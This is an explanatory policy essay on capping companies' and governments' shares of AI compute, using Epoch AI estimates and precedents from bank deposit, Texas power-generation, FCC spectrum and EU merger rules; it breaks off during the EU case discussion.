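# Caps on AI compute share: limiting companies and limiting states

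## What is a compute share cap, and who holds the compute now?

Compute is the computing power that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's own TPUs. A compute share cap is a rule that no single holder may control more than a stated fraction of a stated total of compute. One government could impose a cap on the companies under its jurisdiction, or several governments could accept one for themselves. The difference matters most for compute that a state owns, finances, directs or could lawfully commandeer, because a cap written for companies may not cover any of it.

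A cap has three parts: a holder, a total and a limit. The rule is then

holder's compute ÷ total compute ≤ limit.

The limit sets a minimum number of holders. For all the compute to be held, a 25% limit requires at least four holders and a 10% limit at least ten. The limit does not determine where they are, so ten companies with a tenth each could all answer to the same government.

The total is harder to estimate because chipmakers do not consistently disclose what they sell. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its *AI Chip Sales* covers the five largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and draws on company revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports. To add up different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then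 multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ from them.

By this measure, chipmakers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operational if chips take one quarter to go from delivery to use, and about 12 million if they take two. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, which is about 9% of the chips delivered, 11% of the middle figure and 15% of the lowest. Its compliance with a 10% cap would therefore depend on the assumed installation time. Bookkeeping errors can also change a company's measured share. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records one, corrected in April, that had inflated the world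 total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%, which is enough to move the share of a company with a quarter of the total by more than a percentage point.

The total also grows very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a company exactly at its cap could have tripled its own compute that year without exceeding it. A share cap limits how much compute a company or state has relative to everyone else, but does not limit the absolute amount.

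A law capping compute share would need a stricter definition of who holds compute than researchers do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", and notes that some of the compute it assigns to a technology company may belong partly to a data-centre developer or outside investors.

### Why compute, of all things

People who worry about concentrated power focus on compute because it could replace other people's cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders, and that this dependence spreads power through a society. It argues that AI systems able to do those jobs would remove this check. The number of AI workers someone could run would depend on how much compute they controlled and how much each copy needed.

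Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI project might run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-equivalent system, each working about five times a person's hours. The estimate assumes that a copy needs no more computation than a human brain, which nobody has shown, and elsewhere Forethought says "millions or billions". The risk also depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, when Forethought wrote. But even if the estimate is wrong, more compute would still allow a larger AI workforce.

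A cap on compute share limits how many AI workers one holder can run relative to everyone else. If all holders ran equally efficient systems, one with a quarter of the world's compute could run one AI worker for every three run by the rest, and one with half could match the rest combined. The cap protects against concentrated power only if the holders are independent. Four holders with a quarter each are no safeguard if one authority can direct all four. That authority may well be a government, since Forethought names heads of state and military officials, alongside the leaders of AI projects, as the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

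### Who owns, hosts and uses the compute

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre fleets (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and almost 4 million of those were its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. A cap limiting each company to 25% of the world total would therefore have affected only Google.

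These shares may already have changed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, equal to two-fifths of all the compute Google had owned nine months earlier. Some of these may have gone to other customers, since Broadcom had planned to start selling TPUs to companies besides Google in 2026, including Anthropic.

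The companies that build the best-known models own little compute themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs each get only part of a parent company's fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much compute five American developers had for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The last column below compares the median estimates with a world total of 16 million in operation.

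| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Together that is a little under two-fifths. Much of the rest runs advertising and content recommendation, smaller developers' models, openly available models and the like. But OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the industry. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share reaches about 80% within five years.

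Owning, hosting and using compute are separate, so anyone designing a cap has to choose which to count. The owner has the chips, the host country has the data centre, and the user runs its own work on the machines, often as a tenant. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX owns it, the United States hosts it and Anthropic uses it. The three can also be in different countries. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* relays a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, which allowed it to work legally with hardware that US rules keep out of China. A cap based on ownership would not count those chips towards ByteDance's share, or most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use towards theirs.

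China's share depends heavily on whether compute is counted by location or by owner. An older Epoch AI count of chip clusters by location, cited by NDTV, gave the United States about 75% and China 14–15%. Epoch AI's ownership estimate gives China just over 5%. Part of the gap arises because a count by location can include any machine in China, while the ownership estimate initially left out chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) later estimated the smuggled chips at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. Adding the median would raise China's ownership share to about 9%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in dates and coverage. China's share has fallen as American companies have bought more, and lists of known clusters are incomplete.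 The Federal Reserve (2026), which charts Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds for that reason.

A newer count by location gives a figure in between. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an analysis of customs records from October 2026, which finds that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports Epoch AI's yearly figures second-hand as 60–63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

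China's share rises again when compute is counted by use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds rented foreign cloud capacity to legal purchases, smuggled chips and domestic production, and estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world's compute. If a treaty limited every country to 10%, China would comply if the treaty counted ownership, be almost exactly at the limit if it counted location, and probably exceed it if it counted use. The United States would be far over the limit by all three measures.

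### Separating the layers

Vertical separation bars a company from operating at several layers of the AI industry, such as chips, cloud and model development. It is an older and more familiar idea than capping shares of compute. The fullest version is in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by two American law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024). They divide the industry into hardware, cloud computing, models and applications, and find that a few companies are dominant at several of these layers. They think the most useful separation would bar companies that rent out cloud compute from also building models or applications. Cloud computing would then be sold to all customers, much as a utility sells electricity.

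Narechania and Sitaraman want to prevent favouritism. A cloud company with its own models has a reason to give them the best chips, or better prices, at the expense of rivals who rent from it. US law dealt with a similar conflict in 1906, when the Hepburn Act barred railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. Regulators could instead let a cloud company keep its models and require it to treat every customer alike. Narechania and Sitaraman think this rule would usefully complement a ban but would probably be second best on its own, because someone would have to monitor prices and conduct, whereas a ban only requires checking which businesses a company is in. They are less strict about the layers below models, and would accept one company supplying both chips and cloud services if regulators judged that this improved service.

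This seems a sound remedy for favouritism, but it does little to limit how many chips a company owns, because the owner loses only the right to build models with them. If a US law made Google give up DeepMind, DeepMind would rent its compute, as Anthropic does now, and the remaining cloud company could still own 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total.

Splitting up companies does even less to limit governments. A government can reach the compute held by all the companies under its jurisdiction, plus whatever the state holds itself, and dividing one company into two doesn't change that total. If every American hyperscaler separated its cloud business from its models, the successor companies would still be American and would together still own 71% of the world's AI compute. A domestic cap that made Google sell its surplus to other American companies wouldn't change the total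 either. It would fall only if the chips went abroad.

The number of companies may matter even when the total doesn't. With more companies, a president who wanted to use the country's data centres for his own purposes would need more executives to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or go to court. Forethought thinks the danger is significantly higher when a single project leads the field, but still serious when several companies are about equally capable, since senior officials could use their position to gain control of the systems. More companies would slow a government down, but how much depends on its legal powers over them, which separation does not change. Narechania and Sitaraman also favour public options, services that the public sector provides alongside private ones. These might add to the compute the state holds, since a public cloud for AI would be in government hands.

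### Limits on nations

A limit must apply to a whole country to change how much compute its government can reach. A country that controls the supply of advanced chips can limit how much compute buyers in each other country may receive. States can also sign a treaty in which each agrees to cap its own compute if the others do the same. Or they can pool their frontier compute, the part suited to the most capable models, under a body they jointly own and govern.

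## How would a cap on companies work inside one country?

No legislature seems to have considered a cap on companies' shares of AI compute, and no published proposal seems to set one out in detail. The nearest American bills are two from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, which Perticone describes in *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI*, and neither would cap shares. The first, unveiled in March 2026, would stop the construction of AI data centres until the industry has safeguards. This would tend to freeze each company's share where it stood, which would favour the companies already ahead. The second, announced in June, would give the federal government half the stock of AI companies. This would leave the chips with their present owners and give the government a say over all of them.

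In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would outlaw AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual tasks and require developers of other advanced models to get government authorisation. These rules would not limit how much compute each company may hold.

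*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) comes closest to a worked-out design. It proposes limiting the number of calculations that companies run (FLOPs, or floating-point operations) and letting them trade allowances. The paper proves that a rational company in its model would use fewer FLOPs than without the scheme. But the scheme is a way to reduce waste, and tradable allowances do little to limit concentration because the richest company can buy everyone else's.

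American regulators have capped companies' shares of bank deposits, power stations and mobile spectrum, and their rules show most of the choices that a compute cap would involve.

### Bank deposits

In 1994 Congress made it easier for banks to merge across state lines, but set a national limit to stop a few of them from taking over the industry. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American group that opposes corporate concentration, reproduces the statute in *Market Share Cap*. Regulators may not approve an interstate merger if the resulting bank would control more than 10% of all deposits in insured American institutions. They count the deposits of every insured affiliate, so a banking group can't escape the limit by keeping its subsidiaries separate.

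The 10% limit on a bank's share of American deposits applies only to mergers, so a bank can pass it by attracting more customers. Regulators may also waive the limit when a bank is failing, since a large competitor may be the only buyer able to rescue it. JPMorgan Chase already held more than 10% of deposits in 2023, when it bought First Republic, which had just failed. The limit stops the largest banks from buying healthy rivals in other states, but it didn't keep JPMorgan below 10% or make it shrink afterwards.

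Congress later used the same approach for the liabilities of financial companies. Under the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title, a financial company may not make an acquisition that would take it above 10% of all financial companies' liabilities. The Federal Reserve Board can waive this limit if the company is buying a failing bank or if the purchase would add only a trivial amount to its liabilities.

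A cap on mergers would not stop hyperscalers from growing the way they mostly do, by buying or designing chips and building data centres. The exemption for failing companies could also increase concentration. If a fall in AI spending bankrupted smaller data-centre operators, hyperscalers would be among the few buyers with enough money, and the exemption would let them buy the chips when ownership was already becoming more concentrated.

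### Power stations in Texas

Texas has a stricter rule. Under the Texas Utilities Code's *Limitation of Ownership of Installed Capacity* (1999), a power generation company may not own and control more than 20% of the generating capacity in a power region, including plants elsewhere that can deliver electricity to it. The main region is ERCOT, the grid that serves most of the state. The limit applies however a company got its plants, including by building them or by merging with another company.

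The surrounding chapter, the Texas Utilities Code's *Restructuring of Electric Utility Industry*, defines capacity to include plants that supply only their owner and plants that will connect to the grid and start operating within 12 months. The state's utility commission adds up the capacity of a company and its affiliates, then subtracts any capacity the company has sold in the auctions the law provides for.

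A compute law could borrow both parts of the definition. Google uses many of its chips for its own services, and a cap that counted only the chips companies rent out would leave those out. The 12-month rule would help with chips that are not yet in a data centre. If a law counted every chip delivered or due within a year, a company's share would no longer depend on assumptions about installation time.

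The words "own and control" weaken the limit, because capacity that a company only owns or only controls may not count. A 2007 bill in the Texas Legislature would have extended the limit to capacity that a company owned or controlled, in any combination, but the code still has the old wording. This gap would matter far more for compute, because renting is so common. SpaceX owns Colossus 1 and Anthropic rents it, so lawyers could argue that neither company both owns and controls the chips.

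The cap does not apply to city-owned utilities or electric cooperatives. They still must report their capacity to the commission, and the definition of the total seems to include their plants. If so, a city that builds a power station slightly raises the amount private companies may own.

A company above the limit has to propose a way to get below it. It can sell plants, swap them for plants in another region, auction the right to their output or sell the right to capacity for at least four years. The commission can alter the plan but can't add a requirement to sell plants. If no plan is ready in time, the commission can order the company to auction rights to the excess. For compute, a four-year sale of usage rights would be almost as good as selling the chips, since much faster ones would be available by the time the rights expired.

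The cap has affected a few companies, though not very severely. The 1999 law makes an allowance for companies affiliated with a utility that had more than 27% of a region's capacity that January, so legislators evidently knew of at least one company above the limit. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Substantive Rules. Chapter 25. Electric* set out how companies above 20% should file their plans. When Vistra Energy wanted to buy Dynegy, the commission's staff recommended that the two companies sell at least 1,281 megawatts of capacity first, according to RTO Insider's *Vistra Balks at Divesting 1,281 MW in Dynegy Merger*. The commissioners then approved the merger on conditions that let the companies avoid selling, according to RTO Insider's *Texas PUC Conditionally Approves Vistra-Dynegy Merger*.

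Ordinary competition law has sometimes been stricter than the cap. In 2025 a Texas judge proposed an order finding that Constellation and Calpine would stay within the 20% cap after merging, according to MLex's *Proposed Texas order on Constellation-Calpine deal would clear deal in state* (2025). Texas and the federal Department of Justice sued anyway, arguing that the merger would reduce competition. Texas Scorecard's *Paxton, Trump DOJ Secure Settlement to Protect Texans From Higher Energy Costs* reports that the companies agreed to sell two Texas plants.

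Since 2019, the cap has made some mergers easier. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1211*, a merger needs the commission's approval if it would give a company more than 10% of a region's capacity, but the commission must approve it unless the company would exceed 20%. A compute cap could also make mergers easier. Once a law sets the limit at 20%, companies will argue that 19% must be acceptable, and legislators may agree. Legislators may also raise the cap. The Texas Legislature's *HB3054* proposed raising the Texas cap to 25% in 2023, but it was still 20% in 2026.

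### Mobile spectrum

Mobile phone companies need radio frequencies, and each place has a limited number of them. From 1994 until the end of 2002, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses those frequencies, limited how much spectrum one company could hold. According to the FCC's *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review Spectrum Aggregation Limits for Wireless Telecommunications Carriers* (1999), no company could have a significant interest in more than 45 megahertz (MHz) of commercial mobile spectrum in the same area. The FCC raised the limit to 55 MHz for rural areas in 1999. The rule applied to about 180 MHz of spectrum, so 45 MHz was about a quarter of the total, and each area had room for at least four companies. It covered only commercial mobile services, so it did not limit the frequencies held by the armed forces and other government users.

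The FCC had detailed rules about affiliates. It attributed a company's spectrum to anyone who owned 20% or more of the company, whether or not their shares carried votes. It also attributed the spectrum to directors, managers who could influence prices or services, and partners in some joint marketing deals. Small businesses and rural telephone companies could own up to 40% before the spectrum counted as theirs, and in 1999 the FCC extended this exception to passive institutional investors. Loans did not count, and options to buy shares counted only once the holder exercised them.

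The AI industry would need rules like these, because cloud companies and chipmakers often invest in the developers that buy from them. Under a 20% test, a cloud company that owned a fifth of a developer would have to add the developer's compute to its own. Excluding loans would be riskier. Companies borrow heavily to build data centres, and a lender with enough influence over a borrower could affect how it used its chips, even though the law wouldn't count any of that compute as the lender's.

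The spectrum cap constrained large carriers. Nobel (2001) reported in *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* that Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream were all at the 45 MHz limit in several markets. According to the Los Angeles Times (2001), large carriers wanted more spectrum to improve call quality and offer faster wireless services. In November 2001, the FCC voted 3 to 1 to raise the limit to 55 MHz everywhere and then abolish it from January 2003.

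Only two years earlier the FCC had kept the cap, because it thought a fixed number gave companies certainty and didn't want to rely on reviewing each merger separately. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002) explains that it changed its mind because carriers were now seriously competing and less burdensome tools, including case-by-case review, would be enough. Commissioner Copps voted against the decision. In his *Press Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps* (2001), he noted that almost every industry leader had told him the cap played an important part in the industry's success.

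The FCC was testing for competition, so it made sense to look at the number of carriers. A compute cap might have a different purpose, such as preventing one company from running far more AI workers than anyone else. Customers could have plenty of AI services while one company still held a dangerous share of the chips. Unless the law stated that purpose, a regulator could abolish the cap as soon as the market looked competitive.

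### Which chips to count

A workable compute cap would limit holdings, as Texas does, and attribute them to owners about as strictly as the FCC did. But a Texas power company has to reach the Texas grid and a mobile licence covers a particular area, while a data centre can serve customers on another continent. If a country capped only the chips inside its borders, its companies could build the rest abroad and still serve customers at home. The country would do better to count each company's chips wherever they are, and compare them with the worldwide fleets of all the companies under its jurisdiction.

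A cap that counted only owned chips would miss most of the compute OpenAI and Anthropic use, because they rent it. Adding owned and rented chips together would count many chips twice. A simple solution is to measure ownership and use separately, with a limit on each. Colossus 1 would then count towards SpaceX's share of ownership and Anthropic's share of use, and each set of shares would add up to 100%.

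Any share cap also ties a company's growth to everyone else's. Suppose the cap is 20%, a company holds *h* units and all the other holders together have *R*. The company complies if

*h* ÷ (*h* + *R*) ≤ 0.2, which means *h* ≤ *R* ÷ 4.

Under a 20% cap, a company may hold at most a quarter as much compute as all the others combined. At that limit, it can't buy another chip unless the others buy four, so slow-growing rivals can hold back a fast-growing one by not building.

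### A country with five firms

In a hypothetical world with 100 units of compute, five firms in Country A own 75 units. Country A caps each firm at 20% of the country's compute, or 15 units.

| Firm | Units before | Share of Country A's stock | Units after | Share of Country A's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 25 | 33.3% | 15 | 20% |
| Second | 15 | 20% | 15 | 20% |
| Third | 12 | 16% | 15 | 20% |
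| Fourth | 12 | 16% | 15 | 20% |
| Fifth | 11 | 14.7% | 15 | 20% |
| Total | 75 | 100% | 75 | 100% |

If these five keep all 75 units among themselves, they can comply only by holding 15 each. The largest firm sells 10 units, three each to the third and fourth firms and four to the fifth.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which the FCC used in 1996 to support its spectrum cap. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. Before the cap the index is

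33.3² + 20² + 16² + 16² + 14.7² ≈ 2,238,

and afterwards it is 5 × 20² = 2,000. That is a fall of only about a tenth, although the largest firm has lost two-fifths of its compute. A new firm would make more difference. If it bought all 10 units, the index would drop to about 1,705.

Country A has 75 units in all of these cases, so the cap does not change how much compute its government could reach.

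If the largest firm sells abroad, the national total falls, and so does every firm's limit. Selling 10 units to foreign buyers leaves Country A with 65 and lowers the limit to 13. The second firm, which complied before the sale, now has two units too many, and so does the largest. If they also sold abroad, and the smaller firms bought nothing, the process would stop only when each firm had 11 units and Country A had 55. To avoid this, a government could require firms to sell their surplus at home, or set the cap high enough to leave some slack. At 25%, firms could hold 18.75 units each, and the largest would have to sell only 6.25.

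### A share of the nation's compute, or of the world's?

Country A could instead cap each firm at 20% of the world total. The limit would start at 20 units, and only the largest firm would have to sell anything. Suppose it sells five units to another firm in Country A, and the government of Country B then builds 50 units of its own.

The world now has 150 units, so the 20% cap is 30. The largest firm in Country A can start buying again, although nothing in the country has changed. It can go a little past 30 because its own purchases add to the world total. Everyone else has 130 units, so it can hold up to 32.5, which is 20% of the new total of 162.5. If the other firms in Country A kept the same holdings, it would then own 37% of the national stock, a larger share than it had before the cap.

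Capping a company's share of the world's compute is a poor way to protect people from a powerful company in their own country. Country B's chips do nothing to restrain a company in Country A, and Country B might even cooperate with that company. Some people would welcome a cap based on the world total because it lets Country A's firms expand when a foreign state does. But a law meant to keep domestic companies in check should cap their share of the national total.

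The national total would also be much easier to measure than a world total. Texas requires every owner of generating plants that sells electricity in the state to report its capacity, even utilities that are exempt from the cap. A government could demand similar reports on chips from its own companies, but not from foreign states or smugglers. If the cap were based on a world total, regulators would have to estimate how many chips those groups hold. Domestic companies would then have a reason to push for high estimates, since every five extra units in the total would allow each of them one more.

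A cap based on a national total can be very strict in countries with little compute. If a country had five of the world's 100 units and set a 20% cap, each of its companies could own only one unit, which might be too little to compete with anyone. A cap based on the world total makes more sense there, or perhaps no cap at all. The case for using a national total is strongest in the United States, where Google's quarter of the world's compute is around a third of what American companies own.

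### Would a cap weaken the country against its rivals?

The usual objection to restricting AI companies is that it would help foreign competitors, especially China. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* reports that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, used this argument against the moratorium on new data centres. *AI Cap-and-Trade* discusses the broader argument that a country in an AI arms race can't risk impeding its developers at all. The worry is more serious when a rival has state backing, because it could use its country's entire stock of compute for a single project.

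This argument works better against a moratorium, which stops the national stock of compute from growing, than against a share cap, which redistributes it. If Country A had 75% of the world's compute before its firms complied, it still has 75% afterwards, provided the surplus stays at home. Spreading the compute among more firms might even help the country. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that entrenched technology companies could stifle domestic innovation and leave the United States at a long-term disadvantage to China. However, that prediction concerns competition policy in general, and nobody has tested it on a compute cap.

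The reply is weaker on growth. A company at its limit has to wait for the others to grow, and they may not have the money or the customers to build as quickly. If chips are scarce, other buyers will take the ones it leaves, but some will be foreign. If chips are plentiful, perhaps nobody will order them. Either way, a tight cap could slow the growth of the national stock even though it doesn't reduce that stock at the start. The danger is smaller when several companies are well below the limit and expanding.

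Splitting up fleets could also slow the largest training runs. In the example, Country B could use all 50 of its new units to train one model, while the largest fleet in Country A would fall from 25 units to 15. With equally efficient chips, a run that took 90 days on 25 units would take 150 days on 15. A cap would cause this kind of delay only if a developer wanted more chips for one run than the cap left it after serving its customers, and couldn't rent the rest. A cap on ownership alone would let it rent from other companies, though their chips may be in distant data centres, and slower connections between sites make it harder to train one model. A cap on use would prevent it from renting the extra chips.

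Companies were far from this point at the end of 2025. A cap at 20% of the world total would have allowed each company about 4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what OpenAI used for all its work. Google would have had to give up about a million but could still have supplied everything Google DeepMind used. Even a cap at 20% of the American stock would have allowed around 3 million. But OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the industry, so a cap that was harmless in 2025 could start to affect their training within a few years.

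Smaller fleets would probably do less harm to the search for better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues techniques behind leading models and calculates how many developers could have found under various limits on compute. It concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. One limit it considers would allow a developer five H100s, while a share cap in a country like the United States would allow millions. The study is about discovering techniques, though, and a country may need very large fleets to make full use of them.

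The government could grant waivers for exceptionally large training runs. The FCC created a similar process in 1999 for companies that needed more spectrum for third-generation mobile services. Waivers would prevent most of the harm to training, since a company could go above its limit for a few months and then return to it. But officials would decide which company could train the country's largest models, and could demand something in exchange. A cap with generous waivers might therefore reduce companies' power over one another while increasing the government's power over all of them.

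## Would a domestic cap reach the state itself, or firms that a state backs?

A domestic cap would reach states and the firms they back only in part. A cap written for companies would probably miss the chips that a government owns itself, and it would leave intact the government's powers over the capped companies. It could reach foreign state-owned companies operating in the country, but a regulator would have to add up the compute of all the companies that one foreign government controls. It would reach almost none of the compute that a foreign state backs on its own soil.

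### How governments back compute

The United States, China and the Gulf monarchies differ in how the state is involved in AI computing. The US government commissions supercomputers for its own laboratories. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory. Under Epoch AI's conversion method, that would be roughly 230,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.5% of the 16 million operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Even Solstice isn't purely public, because the department planned to build it with Nvidia and Oracle, using some private money.

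China's government plans where data centres should go, and companies it owns build many of them. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme, which began in 2022, steers data centres towards eight national hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap electricity. The state also owns the three main telephone companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which all run large data centres.

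It is hard to tell how much of China's compute the state owns. Epoch AI estimates that China owns just over 5% of the world total, but that figure covers every company based in the country, and Epoch AI warns that it "does not mean Chinese government ownership". It would include private companies such as ByteDance as well as the state-owned China Mobile. A regulator who treated the 5% as the Chinese state's holding would overstate what the state owns, although the state may be able to command that much compute.

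In the Gulf, state investment funds control or part-own the companies that buy AI chips. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025 and controls it. G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose shareholders include the state fund Mubadala, is building Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips.

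### The government's own chips

American antitrust law doesn't apply to the federal government. Flamingo Industries, which made mail sacks for the US Postal Service, lost its contract and sued, claiming that the Postal Service was trying to create a monopoly in mail-sack production. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Flamingo, in an opinion available on FindLaw.

The Court held that people could sue the Postal Service, because Congress had given it the power "to sue and be sued", but that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, did not cover it. The lower court had treated these two issues as one. The Act applies to any "person", and the Court held that the United States is not one. Congress had given the Postal Service a lot of independence but had kept it within the executive branch, so it still counted as the United States. As support, the Court noted that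 the Postal Service had to deliver everywhere, did not seek profits, and had powers that no private company has, such as taking land for public use.

The result might have been different if Congress had made the Postal Service a federal corporation, which it considered doing. The Sherman Act's definition of a person includes corporations that exist under American law, and the Court said it would then have had to consider whether that included federal ones. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Petitioner*, the Clayton Act, which governs mergers, defines a person the same way. If Congress copied that definition into a compute cap, the Department of Energy would almost certainly be exempt. The courts would have to decide whether a federal corporation that ran a national AI cloud was exempt too.

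Congress could avoid the problem by naming federal agencies in the cap. Enforcing it would be harder, because the regulator and the agency with too many chips might both answer to the president. Refusing to fund chips above the limit would be a better tool. At the least, Congress could require exempt agencies to report their chips, much as Texas requires city-owned utilities to report, and leave those chips out of the total so that government purchases don't raise the companies' limits.

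Individual American states may own some public compute. The *Flamingo* opinion notes that the Sherman Act binds state governmental bodies, but under the state-action doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Act does not cover what a state does as a sovereign. In *Parker*, the Court allowed California to organise the sale of raisins to keep prices up. A private company can also rely on the doctrine if the state has a clearly stated policy of replacing competition and actively supervises the company.

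If a state chose one company to run a public AI cloud and supervised it closely, the company could argue that the ordinary antitrust laws, and any compute cap that borrowed their wording, did not apply to it. This should be easy to fix, because the state-action doctrine depends on Congress not having said in the Sherman Act that it applies to states. A cap that expressly covered state governments and their contractors would make the company's argument much weaker.

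China's competition law covers state-owned companies but gives some of them special protection. Under Article 8 of the Anti-Monopoly Law (Article 7 before the 2022 amendments), the state protects companies' lawful operations and supervises their conduct and prices in industries that the state-owned economy controls and that matter to national security or to the "lifeline" of the national economy. The government named telecommunications as an industry of this kind in 2006, so China Mobile could claim that the article protects its data centres too.

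Article 8 still forbids these companies to use their position to harm consumers, and in 2011 Chinese regulators publicly investigated China Telecom and China Unicom over their prices for broadband access. But the state would be enforcing a cap against companies whose managers it appoints and whose profits it shares. If Chinese leaders wanted China Mobile to have more compute than the cap allowed, they would probably change the cap.

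### Foreign state companies on home soil

A foreign state-owned company would have trouble escaping a domestic cap by claiming immunity. Foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts, but the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 makes an exception for commercial activity. Courts decide whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. If Humain rented out servers in Virginia, it would be doing what any cloud company does, even if the Saudi government wanted the business for strategic reasons. A foreign intelligence service that ran its own chips inside an embassy would have a much stronger claim to immunity.

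Many state-backed companies wouldn't qualify for immunity. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that ownership makes a company an instrumentality of a foreign state only if the state itself holds a majority of the shares, so a subsidiary of a state-owned parent does not get immunity through ownership. The Sherman Act's definition of a person also includes corporations that exist under foreign law. The Act can therefore cover a foreign government's company while exempting a laboratory that belongs to the US government.

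Collecting a fine from a foreign state is harder than winning the case, because American law protects some of the state's property from seizure. But data centres need land, permits and a lot of electricity, so a government could make any of these depend on staying below the cap.

Minority stakes would be a bigger problem than immunity. In October 2025 a group of investors agreed to pay about $40 billion for Aligned Data Centers, an American operator with more than five gigawatts of capacity running or planned. The group included BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi. A cap that counted only companies under a foreign state's control might attribute none of Aligned's capacity to Abu Dhabi. Under the 20% ownership test that American regulators once used for mobile spectrum, attribution would depend on how the investors divided the shares. Aligned also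 mainly supplies buildings and power, so a rule that counted chips would attribute them to its tenants.

### Several state companies, one owner

A foreign state could also divide its compute among several companies and keep each below the limit. A similar problem arose in European merger law in 2016, when the French energy company EDF and China General Nuclear (CGN) planned to develop three nuclear power stations together in Britain. The European Commission could review the deal only if each company had EU sales above €250 million. The companies said that the Commission had no jurisdiction because CGN's European sales were too small.

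The European Commission's *Case M.7850* (2016) rejects this argument by considering CGN's owner as well as CGN itself. Two state-owned companies count as separate only if each can make its decisions independently of the other and of the state. The Commission asks whether a company sets its own strategy, business plan and budget, and whether the state could coordinate the companies' commercial conduct, either by ordering them to cooperate or by making cooperation easier.

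CGN had some evidence of independence. A Chinese law bars the government from intervening in the legitimate business of state companies. SASAC, the central government body that supervises state-owned companies, held 90% of CGN's shares, but CGN said the two shared no directors. CGN also said its confidentiality policy kept it from exchanging sensitive information with other state companies.

The Commission gave more weight to SASAC's powers. Under Chinese law SASAC could appoint and remove senior managers, assess them each year and decide their rewards and punishments. Companies had to send it their annual investment plans and report any projects they added later. There was also some evidence of coordination in the industry. In 2014 CGN had joined an alliance with other Chinese nuclear companies, including its rival CNNC. The World Nuclear Association, which the Commission quotes, said the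 government had directed the alliance's creation, with the aim of eliminating "detrimental or unseemly competition in export markets".

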